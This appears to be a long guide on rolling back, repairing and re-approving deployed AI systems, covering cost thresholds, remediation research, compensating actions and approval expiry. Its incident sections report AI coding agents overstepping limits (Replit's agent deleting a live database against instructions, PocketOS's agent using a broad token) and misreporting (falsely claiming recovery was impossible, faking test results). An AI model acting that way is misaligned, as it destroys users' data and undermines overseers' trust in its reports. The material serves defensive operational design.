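Whether to revert before the evidence is complete depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a needless rollback costs $5,000 in staff time and lost features, while waiting costs $95,000 if the fault is real. Let p be the chance that it is real. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × $95,000, and reverting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $5,000. The two are equal when

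p = 5,000 / (5,000 + 95,000) = 5%

The operator should revert once the chance of a fault passes 5%. This policy would save money compared with waiting for certainty, although most people would find it uncomfortable because 19 in 20 of the rollbacks made right at that threshold would turn out to be needless.

Given these trade-offs, even weak evidence can justify a rollback. Suppose 2% of updates have a serious fault, and expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 12 faulty ones and 147 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has about a 7.5% chance of a serious fault, up from 2%, which is enough to justify reverting it.

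The threshold for reverting depends on the fallback. If reverting means human-only operation with a large backlog, a needless rollback might cost $50,000, which raises the threshold to about 34%. Besides being fast, a cheap, well-tested reversion therefore lets the operator roll back when they only suspect a problem.

These figures will usually be guesses, and the damage from waiting is the hardest to estimate because it includes harm to users that may never appear in the company's accounts. But an operator who writes down rough figures in advance can argue about them calmly. During an incident, the downsides of reverting are immediate and obvious, so people tend to give them too much weight.

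### Thresholds that miss: two robot experiments

In a real incident, it is often unclear when the fault began or how bad it was. Researchers working with simulated robots can create the fault themselves and have the simulator score every attempt.

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg in a hole. Each run had 13 training rounds, and each round produced new versions of the robot's skills. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers swapped in versions they had damaged by adding random noise to the skills' parameters. The system deployed every version and restored the previous one if the score fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

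They did this four times with different random starting points. Three runs caught all three damaged versions. The other run caught none, because the scores had fallen by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% drop that the rule allowed. No run rolled back an undamaged version.

The overall detection rate of 75% (nine of twelve) is therefore a poor guide for an operator with a single robot, whose trigger might work every time or never. When Qin and colleagues varied the amount of damage, the trigger never responded to the milder levels. One mildly damaged version scored 13.6% worse, but the threshold was 15%, so an operator who uses that threshold is in effect accepting any smaller loss.

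A baseline that moves with recent results can also miss a slow decline. If a system gets 5% worse every round, its score is always about 10% below the median of the previous three rounds, so a 15% trigger never goes off. Yet after ten rounds the system has lost 40% of its performance. The operator should also compare each result with a fixed baseline, such as the score when someone last approved the system.

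The researchers also tried a check before release. They ran the old and new versions 30 times each and kept the new one only if its average score was within 10% of the old one's. The check rejected all twelve damaged versions, as expected, since the researchers had chosen a level of damage well above the limit. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because training can make a version worse even when no one damages it deliberately.

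A related experiment tested whether a rollback works once it has started. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) installed upgraded skills on a simulated robot arm, then made conditions worse by adding sensor noise, delaying the arm's movements, changing the objects it had to handle, or all three. A monitor could let the new skill continue, restrict it, escalate the problem or roll back.

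In five runs of 48 rollback attempts each, 79.6% of attempts restored a safe working state (the paper's abstract gives 79.8%), leaving about 49 failures in 240 attempts. Success rates for the four kinds of disturbance ranged only from 78.3% to 81.7%, and they varied so much between runs that no kind was clearly harder than the others.

A plausible reason for the failures is that the disturbance was in the robot's surroundings, and the old skill relied on the same noisy sensors as the new one. To check for this, an operator can run both versions on the same inputs, with only one in control. If both perform worse than before, the release is probably not the cause and a rollback may not help. The researchers ran versions side by side like this before activating new ones, and found 40% of the problems they detected before activation this way.

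A success rate of 79.6% only slightly weakens the case for reverting early. In the cost example, it reduces the expected saving on a real fault from $95,000 to about $75,600 and raises the threshold for reverting from 5% to 6.2%. This calculation assumes that a failed rollback does no more harm than waiting, which was not true at Knight Capital. Both experiments were small simulations from the same research group, so we can't use their percentages to predict how often a chatbot's rollback would work.

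### GuardedAct: deciding which repairs can run automatically

An automatic system could do more than revert. It could also restart a server or move traffic elsewhere, and some of these repairs are riskier than others. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose a scoring system called GuardedAct to decide which repairs need a person's approval. It works like this:

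1. A language model reads a diagnosis of the failure and suggests repairs from a fixed list of five types.
2. A simulator tries each repair on a simplified copy of the system.
3. GuardedAct estimates the repair's blast radius, B, a measure of how much damage it might do to other services. It looks at every service within three steps of the one under repair, multiplies the service's traffic by the share of simulated time for which it became clearly slower or less reliable, and adds up the results.
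4. It combines B with a reversibility value, r, between 0 and 1, which the researchers set for each type of repair using 30 past recoveries.
5. If the resulting score is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically. Otherwise it goes to a person.

The score is 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r), where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs under consideration. A configuration rollback has an r of 0.90, so even with the largest blast radius it scores 1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.90 and runs automatically. A restart has an r of 0.10, so with the same blast radius it scores 0.10 and needs approval.

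| Repair | Reversibility (r) | Score at the largest blast radius | Score at half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Limiting the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Draining a server | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a model social network, with five kinds of fault and 100 trials of each. It restored the service in 87.4% of trials, compared with 64.0% when the language model's repairs ran unchecked. It also reduced the share of healthy services damaged by a repair from 25.6% to 5.2%. However, it referred 35% of the repairs to people, and the simulation added about 8 seconds.

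Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but it also reduced successful recoveries from 94% to 65% and increased the share of repairs that needed a person from 5% to 80%. The researchers recommend a value between 0.55 and 0.70.

The formula has a serious gap for AI rollbacks. A configuration rollback can never score below 0.90, so at the recommended thresholds it always runs automatically, no matter how many services it might disrupt. Knight Capital's removal of its new code would presumably have passed. An operator should lower r for any release that has changed the format of stored data or has not been through a rollback test. The blast radius is also scored relative to the worst proposed repair, so if every repair is dangerous, one that is half as dangerous as the worst still gets a fairly good score. The operator therefore needs an absolute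 limit as well. The simulator measures only delays, errors and traffic, so it would not detect that a restored model gives bad advice.

### Automatic and human triggers

*Statement 36* of the Australian government's AI technical standard, released in July 2025, recommends that agencies automate rollback to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). For other failures, it recommends that people analyse the problem and decide what to do. Agencies can meet the standard without following these recommendations.

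Splitting the decision between programs and people makes sense because they fail in different ways. A program can react within seconds at any hour, but only to conditions that someone has anticipated. A person can notice that fifty unusual complaints describe the same problem, but may be asleep, want to be sure first, or hesitate to embarrass a colleague.

Automatic rollback can be worthwhile despite false alarms. If a rollback could fix every real fault, reverting on every alarm would be far better than waiting at the costs given above, even with the 11.0% false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues found for Microsoft's AI services. But many alarms come from problems that an older version wouldn't fix, such as a network failure, so each automatic trigger should be specific to faults that a release can cause.

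Automatic triggers also give outsiders a way to interfere. If a surge of thumbs-down clicks starts a rollback, a few thousand coordinated users could force a company back to an older model with a known jailbreak. Complaints are therefore better used to alert people than to start a rollback directly.

For a customer service chatbot, the division might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and each operator would have to work out its own.

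| Condition | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of requests fail for three minutes after a release | The program reverts | Immediate |
| Answers in the wrong language reach ten times their normal rate | The program reverts | Immediate |
| Errors in a graded sample reach the looser limit | The person on call decides, and the program reverts if nobody responds | 15 minutes |
| Complaints about one topic double in a day | Two members of staff read 50 of them and decide | 2 hours |
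| Two expert testers report unease | The rollout pauses for a blind comparison | Same day |

The automatic reversion in the third row matters because an alert has no effect if nobody responds to it. People also need options between doing nothing and a full rollback. They might limit the system to low-risk users or features, as in the deployment corrections toolkit, while they gather more evidence.

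A program that has rolled back a system should not reinstall the new version by itself. The error rate will probably fall after the rollback, and a simple program could treat the lower rate as a fix and reinstall the faulty version, starting the cycle again.

### Who can stop the system, and who can restart it

A human trigger works only if someone has clear authority to use it. Australia added an addendum on AI agents to its standard in June 2026. In it, the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to make a person accountable for what an agent does, and calls for documented escalation paths and for people to be able to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. Authorised staff can pause or stop a system if risks emerge (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). The addendum's introduction mentions kill switches and rollback as ways to restore "the last known safe state".

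One authorised person should be able to stop a system alone. Suppose each of five people on call has an 80% chance of responding within ten minutes. If any of them can revert, the chance that at least one responds in time is 99.97%. If two particular managers must agree, the chance that both respond in time is only 64%, and they might then disagree. The person also shouldn't need permission from whoever is responsible for the product's sales or launch date, because even a stop button like Control Room is of little use if an engineer has to find a senior executive before using it.

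Restarting a system should require more people than reverting it. Once a fallback target is running acceptably, another hour on it usually does little harm, whereas restarting too early exposes users to the same fault again. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a system that is still faulty, two independent reviewers would both approve it only 4% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent than that, particularly if they read the same summary, so the second reviewer should come from another team and reach a view before hearing the first one's. If the fallback itself is doing harm, one person should still be able to switch to the second fallback target without waiting for the reviewers.

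Staff will hesitate to use this authority if a mistake could damage their careers. Someone who stops a system needlessly takes the blame alone for a visible outage, while someone who waits too long shares the blame with everyone else who waited. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 40% chance of a fault but waits because managers criticised the last person who raised a false alarm. In the cost example, waiting has an expected cost of $38,000 and reverting $3,000, so the engineer's decision to wait costs the company an average of $35,000.

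The operator should promise in writing that nobody will be penalized for stopping a system based on an honest reading of the evidence available at the time. The promise should cover contractors and night staff, who are often the first to see a problem and the easiest to dismiss. After a needless stop, reviewers should ask whether the trigger or the information on the screen needs to change. It also helps to record who decided to wait and why, so that waiting carries as much personal responsibility as stopping.

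This protection should not extend to someone who stops a system to sabotage a rival team or to win a pay dispute. A log of who stopped the system and what they could see at the time makes such cases easier to recognise. Requiring a second signature would prevent some of them, but it would also delay every honest stop.

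## What a rollback cannot undo, and how to return to service

A rollback changes what a system will do next, but it doesn't reverse what the faulty configuration has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course mid-task, divides an agent's state into its context and beliefs, and its changes to the outside world. An operator can always roll back the context and beliefs, because they are only data, but can reverse only some of the changes to the outside world.

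*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever makes the repair must already have the authority to write that state back. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. If any condition fails, the operator needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an effect nobody can undo directly. If none exists, the operator can only tell the people affected.

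| What remains after a rollback | What the operator can do | What the operator can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions already issued, such as refused loans | Decide the cases again without waiting for complaints | Plans that people changed because of the first answer |
| Messages | Send a correction | What the readers now know |
| Payments | Cancel those still waiting and ask for the rest back | Money that recipients can't or won't return |
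| Changed records | Write back the earlier values | Values that nobody saved |
| Memory and retrieval data | Delete the faulty entries and anything based on them | Actions that people took on answers drawn from them |
| Later models trained on the faulty outputs | Filter the training data and train again | Versions already in use elsewhere |
| Users who depend on the withdrawn behaviour | Explain the change and offer an alternative | Work and habits they built around it |
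| Downloaded model weights | Publish a warning and a corrected version | Copies on other people's machines |

A rollback cannot undo a model's effect on later models that were trained on its outputs. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, GPT-5.5 was already in training on data that included many model-written examples that mentioned goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had.

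OpenAI doesn't say how much of this came from reused outputs and how much from the reward signal. A harmful habit, such as giving bad medical advice, could spread in the same way as this harmless fondness for goblins, so an operator that withdraws a model should find out which training sets contain that model's outputs.

A developer cannot take back weights that people have downloaded, which is a good reason to run a model as a hosted service for a while before releasing its weights.

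### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives a formal definition of a rollback that uses one. In this design, one part of the system decides what an agent may do, and four others enforce the decision on networks, identities, devices and data. A rollback has three inputs:

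- σ, the agent's current state
- σ₀, the checkpoint to return to
- C, the compensation transcript, which lists every operation with outside effects since σ₀

The system carries out C⁻¹, the available inverses of the operations in C, and returns the agent to σ₀. If the agent has booked a hotel room and charged a card, the system refunds the card and cancels the room.

The idea comes from databases. In 1987 Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long transaction split into steps that each have a compensating step. *POLAR* (2026) describes how SagaLLM adapts sagas to AI agents by preparing the compensating steps in advance and running them in reverse order after a failure.

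Some operations have no inverse. Tallam proposes classifying each action beforehand as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. Tallam has tested the part of the design that makes decisions, but not a full rollback with a live agent.

An operator must also decide how to treat an action that nobody has classified. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), which pairs each of an agent's tools with a compensating action, assumes that a tool without one has no side effects. That is risky because a rollback will skip a payment if an engineer forgot to list the inverse of "send payment". Waghmare and Sufi make the safer assumption that an unrecognised action is irreversible.

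Even a perfect restoration can erase work done on the same data since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later edit in all eight trials. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

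Restored agents can also repeat payments and other completed actions. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in all ten trials that restored an agent using a simulated service, and in none of ten trials without a restore. The operator should therefore keep records of completed steps and used approvals outside the agent, where a rollback can't erase them.

### A worked example: 400 wrong refunds

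Suppose an online shop gives its refund agent a new prompt, and the agent starts treating late parcels as lost. Over 40 hours it approves 1,000 refunds, of which 400 are wrong. The wrong refunds average $60 each and occur at a steady rate of 10 an hour. The agent emails every customer immediately and marks each order as refunded. It also saves a note in its memory that late parcels qualify for a full refund. The shop then restores the previous release bundle.

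The shop has to remove the false note before the restored version handles another case. If the shop's records show which entries the false note influenced, it can delete only the note and those entries, and keep 40 hours of correct notes.

The shop holds each refund for eight hours before sending it to the bank, so 80 of the wrong refunds, worth $4,800, are still waiting. Staff should cancel them at once. If they worked backwards through C as a saga does, they might spend the first hour on memory and emails while another 10 refunds went to the bank.

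The shop has already paid the other 320 refunds, worth $19,200. It can ask for the money back if the law and its own terms allow. If each request costs $8 in staff time and 60% of customers repay, asking is worthwhile only for refunds above about $13 (8 / 0.6), before counting lost goodwill. If the shop asks all 320 customers, 192 return a total of $11,520. The shop loses the other $7,680, plus the $2,560 it spent on asking.

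| Effect | What the shop does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the agent's memory | Deletes it and anything based on it | Restored |
| 80 refunds still waiting | Cancels them | Restored |
| 320 refunds already paid | Asks for the money back | 192 compensated, 128 lost |
| 400 orders marked as refunded | Corrects 272 and leaves 128 | Restored where no refund remains |
| 400 emails | Sends corrections | Partly compensated |
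| Replacements that customers bought elsewhere because of the email | Explains the mistake and considers complaints | Disclosed only |

A complete restoration can be wrong. If the shop reset all 400 order records, its accounts would show 128 customers as having paid for goods when they had kept their refunds.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database that held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent and had told it to change nothing without permission.

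When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit had stated in its documentation, which The Stack quoted, that a rollback included database changes. But Analytics India Magazine had already repeated the false claim, telling readers that the deletion could not be reversed and that the agent's own logs confirmed this.

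An agent's answer about recovery comes from the same model that made the mistake. Unless the agent has inspected the backups, its answer is a guess, however confident it sounds. Lemkin told Fortune that, had he known this, he "would have challenged" the agent's answer.

An agent may also try to undo damage that it cannot undo. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one while trying to move them. When the user asked it to reverse this, the agent looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on people and systems outside the agent.

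The agent's account of its own work is also poor evidence. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) notes that Replit's agent had produced false test results too, and suggests using logs that nobody can alter or that a trusted third party keeps.

People and dashboards can also be wrong about whether data can be recovered. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable on screen, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on behalf of Railway, the database's host. Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). PocketOS began rebuilding its records from a three-month-old backup, payment histories,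 calendars and emails, Botcrawl reports. Railway then recovered everything. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

The dependable way to check is to ask the provider what backups exist and restore one to a separate copy. Restoring to a separate copy also protects the evidence and avoids overwriting the only good data if the backup is incomplete.

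### Designing for reversal

An operator can make more effects reversible by delaying when they become final. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for a whole task at a time. The agent's changes to files go into a temporary copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the task is finished, the system checks all the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them.

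The researchers tested Cordon on 45 tasks designed to end in a harmful action. Without protection, the agent carried out the action in all 45. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of harm Cordon looks for, so its success rate on other tasks could be much lower. Cordon also can't take back a message after releasing it.

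Checking a whole batch can reveal a fault that no single action shows. In one test, an agent had permission to delete files in its workspace, but Cordon blocked a deletion because it covered too many files at once. The refund agent could have a similar limit. If the shop normally refunds two lost parcels an hour, a limit of six would have paused the agent within its first hour.

A delay is simpler to build than a full staging system. Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface and extended it to backups. In the refund example, holding payments for 24 hours instead of eight would have let the shop cancel 240 wrong refunds instead of 80, but the 600 customers who were owed a refund would have waited 16 hours longer.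 The shop should hold the emails for the same period, since customers can't act on a message they haven't received.

Good records make later repairs possible. Vanlightly recommends append-only logs, where entries can be added but never changed. To correct a mistake, someone adds an entry that cancels it, so the history stays complete. The log should hold the earlier value of anything the agent changes, because an entry showing only that the agent set a price to $40 won't help anyone restore the old price.

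A person should approve each action that remains irreversible before the system takes it, which can mean a lot of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of agents at work. Asking before every action that changed something would have produced 1,895 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 per run, and would have paused 18 of 29 harmful actions. A stricter rule that also treated web requests as a way for data to leak out would have paused all 29 with only nine more approval requests. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions. Someone who sees dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them.

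It is also hard to agree on what counts as irreversible. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with an AI's help, agreed with the project's draft labels for only 75, and rated 67 more cautiously. An operator should therefore test each undo procedure instead of trusting the tool's label.

Limiting an agent's permissions prevents some irreversible actions. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, believes the biggest cause of its incident was that the agent had direct access to live data while the application was still in development. Replit now gives its agent a read-only copy of the live database.

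### Returning to service

Before cleaning anything up, the operator should save the faulty bundle, the logs, the inputs, and a copy of the agent's memory as evidence. The refund agent's false note must be deleted, but it is also the best explanation of why the agent kept making the same mistake. The saved copy will contain customers' data, so only the investigators should have access to it.

The operator then has to find every affected case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, proposes linking every action to the records that justified it. When someone discovers a bad record, the operator can follow the links to a limited set of decisions to repair. Rollback was the least studied stage of memory management in the 435 works the survey examined, so an operator may have to build these links itself.

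Without links, the shop has to review all 1,000 refunds. A simple program could compare each one with the courier's delivery record and separate the 400 wrong refunds from the 600 correct ones. Staff should then check a sample of the 600. If the program had wrongly cleared six of them, checking a random half would have more than a 98% chance of finding at least one. The shop should also check refunds from before the new prompt, in case the fault started earlier.

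Fixing the cause usually means fixing more than the model or the prompt. The PocketOS agent found an access token (a digital key) that gave it full control of the customer's Railway account. A better model might not have used the token, but a token with fewer permissions would have protected the database from any model. The refund shop should correct its prompt and add the limit on lost parcels. If it trains its next model on the agent's conversations, it should remove the faulty ones first.

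The corrected system is a configuration that has never run, so it needs a new bundle number and its own approval. Neither the faulty version's approval nor the good record of the version before it is evidence for the corrected system. Reviewers should see what failed, what changed, how the new version handles the cases that went wrong, and which customers are still waiting for a remedy. A useful test is to run all 1,000 refund requests through the new version with the payment and email systems disconnected.

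The operator can then restore traffic in stages, keeping the fallback target ready. Suppose the refund agent first handles 10% of its usual cases, or 2.5 refunds an hour, and staff check each one before the shop pays it. After 24 hours they will have checked 60. If the new version still wrongly approved 2% of refunds, there would be a 30% chance (0.98^60) that all 60 were correct. To reduce that chance to 5%, staff would need to check 149, which takes about 60 hours. The shop should therefore end each stage after a set number of checked cases, not a set number of days.

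Repairing the harm can take much longer than restoring the service. The refund agent could be back at full capacity within a week or two while the shop is still waiting for 320 customers to answer its letters. Someone should remain responsible for those cases after the engineers have moved on to other work.

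## Making an approval expire and revert by itself

A trigger works only if someone foresaw the failure or notices it. Approval expiry covers configurations that nobody is watching. If nobody renews the approval by a set time or event, permission to run the configuration ends and the system reverts to its fallback target without waiting for an alarm. The designer has to decide what should happen when nobody responds, and engineers have made that decision in other systems for decades.

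### Four ways to treat silence

An engineer who changes a router's settings over the network can accidentally cut off the connection needed to change them back. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Configuration* describes a router command for this, "commit confirmed", which activates a new configuration but restores the previous one unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time, 10 minutes by default. An engineer who has lost the connection can't confirm, so the router reverts by itself.

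When several computers keep local copies of a shared file, the server shouldn't let one computer change the file while another relies on an old copy, but it can't wait forever for consent from a computer that has crashed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed giving each computer a lease that expires after, say, 10 seconds. Until then, the server accepts no change to the file without the leaseholder's consent. If the leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits for the lease to expire and then goes ahead, without having to find out whether the leaseholder has crashed or is just slow.

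Short leases limit the wait but need frequent renewal. In the file system Gray and Cheriton studied, 10-second leases cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what checking at every use required. The server's total load was 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have saved little. AI approvals involve the same trade-off, but renewing one takes days of someone's work instead of a few milliseconds.

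Companies use something similar for staff accounts. In Entra ID, a Microsoft product that controls who can use a company's files and programs, reviewers periodically decide whether each person still needs access. The administrator chooses whether anyone not reviewed by the deadline keeps access, loses it, is approved again, or is handled as the software recommends. The software may recommend removing people who haven't signed in for 30 days. That is sensible for unused accounts, but frequent use is poor evidence that an AI system is safe. Users came back more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so a rule like this would have renewed it.

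DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies* describes a closer precedent. A company that runs its models on the platform can require approval before anyone replaces a model, remind reviewers as often as every 12 hours, and set an automatic action if they don't respond. For example, the platform can cancel a replacement that nobody has reviewed within 7 days. This keeps unreviewed changes out but doesn't affect a running model that someone approved years ago.

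| System | What happens if nobody responds | What is in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Junos "commit confirmed" | The router undoes the change after 10 minutes | The previous configuration |
| File lease | The holder's right ends after seconds | Nothing, until the holder asks again |
| Entra access review | The administrator's chosen default applies | Access or no access, depending on the default |
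| DataRobot approval policy | A preset action applies to the waiting change | The running model, if the action is to cancel |

An AI approval can expire the way a router's trial configuration does, but over months instead of minutes. If nobody renews the approval, another configuration replaces the running one. The replacement need not be the previous version. *Confirmed commit with user specified automatic rollback configuration*, a Juniper patent (Subbaiah, 2024), describes a router that switches at the end of the trial to a configuration the user chose beforehand.

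A missing confirmation is weaker evidence of a problem with an AI system than with a router, though. If a manager fails to renew an approval, the system is probably working and the manager is probably busy. The design therefore has to make accidental lapses rare and limit the disruption they cause.

### What the approval covers and what ends it

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable licence for AI systems, with an expiry date and a revocation status that a hospital or insurer could look up. The licence covers the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of people, the controls for stopping it, and its intended use. An operator's release bundle already records several of these, but not the intended use. Approval to answer questions about parcels shouldn't extend to deciding refunds, even if both tasks use the same bundle.

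Many operators don't control the model they have approved. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) points out that a provider can replace the model behind an endpoint (the address where the operator sends requests) without notice. It recommends treating certification as temporary, naming the endpoint and test date in any claim of compliance, and repeating the test on a schedule. An expiry date on the approval limits how long such a change can go unexamined. Running a small fixed set of test inputs every day would catch many of these changes sooner.

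An agent's approval needs more than an expiry date, because the permission can outlast the task or run out halfway through it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for permission that was valid when given but becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. It lists events that should end a permission early, including a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential and corrupted memory. But it also warns that people who have to reauthorise too often get tired of it and start granting broad, lasting permissions.

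Deciding in advance which changes don't matter can reduce the number of requests. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a model in which each permission lists the kinds of change that leave it in force, and any other change suspends it. For the refund agent in the online shop, the list could include an updated calendar of public holidays, but it should not include a note in the agent's memory that works as a new rule, since a note like that helped cause the 400 wrong refunds. Zhang and Zhang also point out that the risk can change even when the configuration hasn't. An agent that moves from testing code to releasing it can do much more damage with the same model and tools.

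Their model also sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. A good record can activate more of the permissions below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise it, because the agent helps to produce its own record. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if a monitor checks every protected action, correctly bounds its effects and is out of the agent's reach, though these conditions are hard to meet in practice.

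Evidence can also stop applying before it is out of date. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested under certain assumptions about the market. A severe disruption makes the test results irrelevant, even if they are only a week old and the agent has not changed. The system could then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations.

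Shajari's design checks permission again when an action takes effect. If the agent's authority shrinks while an order is waiting in a queue, the system rejects the order. The refund agent would need this check too, because its payments wait hours before going to the bank and its approval could expire in the meantime. Shajari has tested the design only on simulated trading.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies expiry to a single request. Each user request produces a certificate that permits only the actions needed for that request. The certificate can expire at a set time, after a number of conversational turns, or once the action is complete. The system then refuses further actions or asks the user to clarify, rather than falling back on the agent's standing permissions, which are usually broader. This is a good rule for other approvals too, because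 an expiry that left broader permissions in force would be worse than no expiry. The prototype supports only time-based expiry, and Zhu and Wang checked that the software handled certificates correctly, but not whether expiry prevented harm.

### An approval for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has corrected its refund agent and approves the new bundle on Monday 1 February 2027. The record might look like this.

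| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration and use | Bundle 43, deciding refunds of up to $150 for lost parcels |
| End date | Monday 7 June 2027 at 10 am, 18 weeks after approval |
| Events that end it sooner | A new model, tool, permission or data source, or a new kind of refund |
| Changes it survives | Holiday calendars and courier addresses, after automatic tests |
| Warnings | To the owner and a deputy 30, 14 and 7 days before, and to the person on call 1 day before |
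| Who may renew it | The head of customer service and a reviewer from another team, or their deputies |
| Evidence for renewal | 149 recent refunds that staff have checked, a list of faults and changes, and a timed switch to the target |
| Grace period | 7 days, in which a person approves every refund |
| Fallback target | Bundle 41, approved until 30 September 2027, then staff |

The approval ends on a Monday morning so that an accidental lapse happens when people are at work. The 149 refunds are a random sample, the same size as the one in the shop's plan for returning to service. The agent's own reports don't count as evidence, for the reason Zhang and Zhang give.

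Renewing an approval needs two people for the same reason that restarting a system after a rollback does. If either refuses, the refusal should take effect immediately. In Microsoft Entra, by contrast, a reviewer can reject someone's access on the first day of a 10-day review, but the person keeps it until the review ends, according to Microsoft's *access reviews faqs*. The same delay would mean nine more days of exposure to a faulty AI system.

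The grace period restricts the agent rather than extending its approval. If an event ended the approval, the restriction should start immediately, because the old evidence no longer describes the system. If someone withdrew the approval because of a known fault, there should be no grace period.

### The fallback target needs its own approval

An expiry could make matters worse if the rollback target didn't need its own approval. Suppose bundle 43's approval lapses because nobody has reviewed the bundle for four months, and the program restores bundle 29, which nobody has reviewed for two years. The shop would have replaced a configuration whose evidence is slightly old with one whose evidence is very old, and which perhaps has known jailbreaks.

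The program should therefore check the target's approval before switching. In the shop's case it works as follows:

1. On 7 June, bundle 43's approval ends and the restricted grace period begins.
2. On 14 June, if nobody has renewed it, the program checks bundle 41. Its approval is valid, so it takes over.
3. If bundle 41's approval also ends with no renewal, on 30 September, the program looks for another approved configuration.
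4. It finds none, so staff decide the refunds.

The list ends with human-only operation, which needs no approved model. If the shop doesn't have enough trained people, the last step is to stop processing refunds and hold the requests in a queue. The program never moves back up the list by itself, because bundle 43 doesn't become safer when bundle 41 expires.

Permissions that depend on an approval should end no later than the approval does. Tallam applies this rule to agents that delegate work, so a helper agent's permission can't last longer than that of the agent that created it. A fallback target's approval should instead outlast the approval of the system it backs up, by at least the grace period plus the time a repair might take. The shop leaves 108 days between 14 June and 30 September.

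The target also has to remain available for that long. OpenAI removed its o3 model from ChatGPT on 26 August 2026 but left the API unchanged, according to a source list in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026). A company planning to fall back on o3 would have lost its target that day if its staff used the model through ChatGPT, but not if they used it through the API. The approval should therefore specify both the model and how staff will access it, and expire before the provider's published retirement date.

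Even a recently approved target may do worse than the configuration it replaces, perhaps because customers have started asking about something new. The operator should run both on the same recent cases about a month before the end date. If the target does badly, it loses its approval and the next one takes its place, or the team has a month to prepare another. The approval record should include the date of this comparison.

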